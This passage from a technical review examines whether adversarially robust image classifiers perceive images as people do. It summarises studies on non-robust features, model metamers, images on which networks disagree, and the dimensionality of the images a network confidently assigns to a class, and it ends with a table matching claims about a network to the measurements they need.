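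They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. It was accurate on unaltered photographs and resisted attacks, although its training included none. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was still accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore seemed to depend on which patterns the data contained.

Li and colleagues retested this result and found less robustness. Their network had 14.35% robust accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and 12.37% under AutoAttack. A network trained on such images by contrastive learning had 0.23% robust accuracy. They also report that the choice of random alterations to the training images makes a large difference. Filtering the data through a robust network therefore doesn't reliably make a new network robust.

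Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case that shows what adversarial training itself does to a faint pattern. Two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best classifier weights the input values by Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose there are two independent values, the first with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the two values are equally predictive.

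The classifier's weights are 1 and 10, which means that the smallest change that flips its answer alters the second value almost exclusively. Training against ℓ2 attacks replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is larger for larger budgets. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The angle between the classifier's gradient and the line joining the two class means falls from about 79° to about 35°, so attacks look more like a step towards the other class.

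The faint pattern keeps about a fourteenth of its former weight, and a larger budget would reduce it further. In the formula, how much weight a pattern loses depends on its ℓ2 norm, not on whether people can see or name it. A visible pattern could therefore lose most of its weight because its norm is small, while a large pattern that people ignore could keep it.

### Images that a network treats as the same

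If robust training leaves a network with only the features people use, two images that the network can't distinguish should also look alike to people. Vision scientists use the term "metamers" for physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. Researchers can make metamers for a network by altering an image until it produces the same response in one of the network's layers as a given photograph does.

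Feather and others earlier found that metamers for the late layers of ordinary ImageNet networks shared nothing with human perception, while those for early layers were somewhat closer to it. According to Reznik and colleagues, a follow-up by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognised them. When people can't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually can't either, so each network seems to ignore some differences that matter to other networks as well as to people.

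Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started from random noise and altered it until a network's last hidden layer responded to it the same way as to a target photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the starting noise, a test that doesn't require them to name anything. For each network, three people judged 100 images.

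For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, people chose the photograph between 0.2% and 9.8% of the time. The rates were much higher for four adversarially trained networks, with one exception.

| Adversarially trained network | Robust accuracy | People chose the photograph | Automatic score after a search for dissimilar matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 52.86% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 51.02% | 82.0% | 3.0% |
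| ResNet18 | 50.92% | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| VGG16 | 48.36% | 38.8% | 1.0% |

Robust training made a large difference, which supports the claim that it brings networks closer to people. But VGG16 and ResNet18 differ by less than 3 points in robust accuracy and by 57 points in people's judgements, so we can't tell from a network's robust accuracy how similar its metamers will look to the originals.

The last column comes from a harder test. Nanda and colleagues repeated the search with an added term that pushed the image away from the target photograph according to LPIPS, the automatic measure of visual similarity. They also used LPIPS to determine whether the result was closer to the photograph or to the noise. Almost every network failed, including the robust ones. So even a network that does well in the ordinary test treats some very different images as the same, but the ordinary search doesn't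 happen to find them.

People didn't judge the images from the harder test. LPIPS was used both to search for these images and to score them, so some may have scored as very different from the target without looking very different to a person. Nanda and colleagues do show examples from robust ImageNet networks that, by their description, look nothing like the target.

Passing the ordinary test also wouldn't show that a network recognises things as people do. A network that copied every pixel into its last hidden layer would never treat two different images as the same, so it would pass perfectly without recognising anything. Nanda and colleagues describe their test as necessary but not sufficient for agreement with people.

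### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested directly whether robust networks and people divide images into the same categories. They used four ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". They searched by adjusting the inputs of the BigGAN generator, so the resulting images contained object-like shapes instead of noise.

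Eight classes make 56 ordered pairs of different classes. With six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images. Sixty people saw 168 images each, so ten people judged every image. They chose between the two classes the networks had given, with no time limit.

On images designed to make two networks disagree, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Ten people judged each image, and the majority answer of nine matched the tenth person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed or on trials where people said they were certain.

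The result near 50% is less informative than it looks because the two networks always give opposite answers. Every choice a person makes matches exactly one of them, so their average agreement with people must be 50%, however well either network matches people on other images. The four scores do average 50.0%.

The individual scores could still have differed. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the other three, but not how close the four are as a group.

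Reznik and colleagues avoid this problem in a further test, where they showed the same images to 17 other robust networks from RobustBench that had played no part in making them. These networks matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The way the images were made did not force these networks to score below people, so the 14-point gap is better evidence that robust networks and people categorise differently.

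The images were still unusual because Reznik and colleagues selected ones that two robust networks disagreed about. Some of the 17 networks had the same type of architecture as the four used to make the images, and all 17 were trained for the same ℓ∞ budget. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they differed from each other about as much as they differed from people.

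The study also didn't test ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robust training made networks more human-like. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan and others that made this comparison on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robust training can therefore make a network more human-like and still leave a large gap between the network and people.

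The more robust of the 17 networks didn't agree with people more. The correlations of two agreement scores with robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered images and network size ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the result fits the weak average link that Hoak, Li and McDaniel found across 144 networks.

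Reznik and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the networks' robustness. Adversarial training keeps a network's answer stable within a small distance of real photographs, but it doesn't directly constrain where the boundaries between categories lie beyond that distance.

### The images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues make the strongest case that robustness and human-like perception go together. They start from the finding that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in roughly 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring images, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

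They argue that this explains why attacks succeed. If a network's set of "cat" images extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog lies close to some image in the set. They model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-10, this contribution is about 510 if d is 10, and 2 if d is 3,060.

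The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets are harder to fool, and this held across the 18 networks tested. The most robust networks still had about 250 directions, far more than real photographs. If photographs represent what people accept, robustness seems to measure progress towards human perception.

But people recognize cats in many images besides natural photographs. A cat picture still looks like a cat after a faint change in any direction in pixel space, so the set of images that people accept as cats strictly speaking has all 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues include only natural images in the human set, which excludes a cat with added noise, so their comparison doesn't answer this objection.

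How much the objection matters depends on how they count directions. Their main estimate is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the images in direction j. Two directions with variances of 1 and 1 count as 2, but variances of 1 and 0.01 count as only 1.02. Faint noise therefore adds very little.

To estimate roughly how much noise would be needed, we assume that photographs of cats vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, and that their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. We then add independent noise to every pixel value, ignoring the limits of the pixel range.

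| Images that people might accept as cats | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 10 |
| Photographs with noise of about 8 levels out of 255 | 10 |
| Photographs with noise of about 25 levels | 13 |
| Photographs with noise as strong as a completely random image | 54 |
| Photographs at half contrast with the same strong noise | 356 |

The objection therefore doesn't remove the gap between people and an ordinary network, with its 3,060 directions, but it may remove the gap between people and the most robust networks. If people could still recognise many cats at half contrast under strong noise, the human set would have a participation ratio above 250. Nobody has measured this by showing people such images.

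The link between robust accuracy and the number of directions may also come partly from the sampling method, which leaves some of the starting noise in the images. An image has to change more before a robust network is 90% confident, so less of the noise remains and the number of directions is lower.

The 90% threshold also excludes typical photographs of the class from a robust network's set but not from an ordinary network's. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its usual confidence on real photographs.

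A network could have the right number of directions and still have the wrong ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions in which photographs vary with those in which each network's set varies. The overlap was only slightly above chance, even for the most robust networks.

They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and so did the images it matched strongly to a string of random letters. The number of directions therefore reflects how easily an optimiser can push the model to a high score, whether or not the text means anything.

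There is some evidence that people recognise more in the sampled images as the sets of directions shrink. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for horses, dogs and deer had 140, 133 and 80 directions, and the researchers could recognise the animals in the images. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, every class had at least 1,397 directions, and the researchers couldn't recognise any of the images. But robust training might produce both the smaller sets and the recognisable images without one causing the other.

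### What a robustness score supports

Robust accuracy applies to one norm, one perturbation budget and photographs like those in the test set, and a better attack may lower it. Within those limits, it shows that, at least on the photographs where the attacks failed, a network's answers don't depend on patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

Robustness doesn't show which patterns a network's answers depend on. In the 283-network comparison, fooling EVA-giant took about as large a change as fooling the adversarially trained networks, yet the attacks on it mainly changed the background. Low robustness doesn't show that a network lacks human features either, because overlap between features could make a network that has them easy to fool. Stronger claims about what a network has learned require separate measurements.

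| Claim about a network | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|
| It makes no use of faint predictive patterns | Relabel images with the target class of small attacks on the network, train a new network on them, and test the new network on ordinary photographs |
| It ignores only differences that people ignore | People's judgements of its metamers, including metamers from a search for the most dissimilar ones |
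| It divides images into categories as people do | People's answers to images on which networks disagree, for networks that played no part in making the images, with ordinary networks as a comparison |
| It accepts as a cat only what people accept | People's answers to images sampled from its confident set, with a threshold matched to its confidence on photographs |
| It relies on the parts of an image that people use | Agreement with human importance maps that played no part in its training |
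| Its smallest successful attacks explain its answers | People's descriptions of the attacked images, without a fixed list of answers, and their predictions of what the network will do with new ones |
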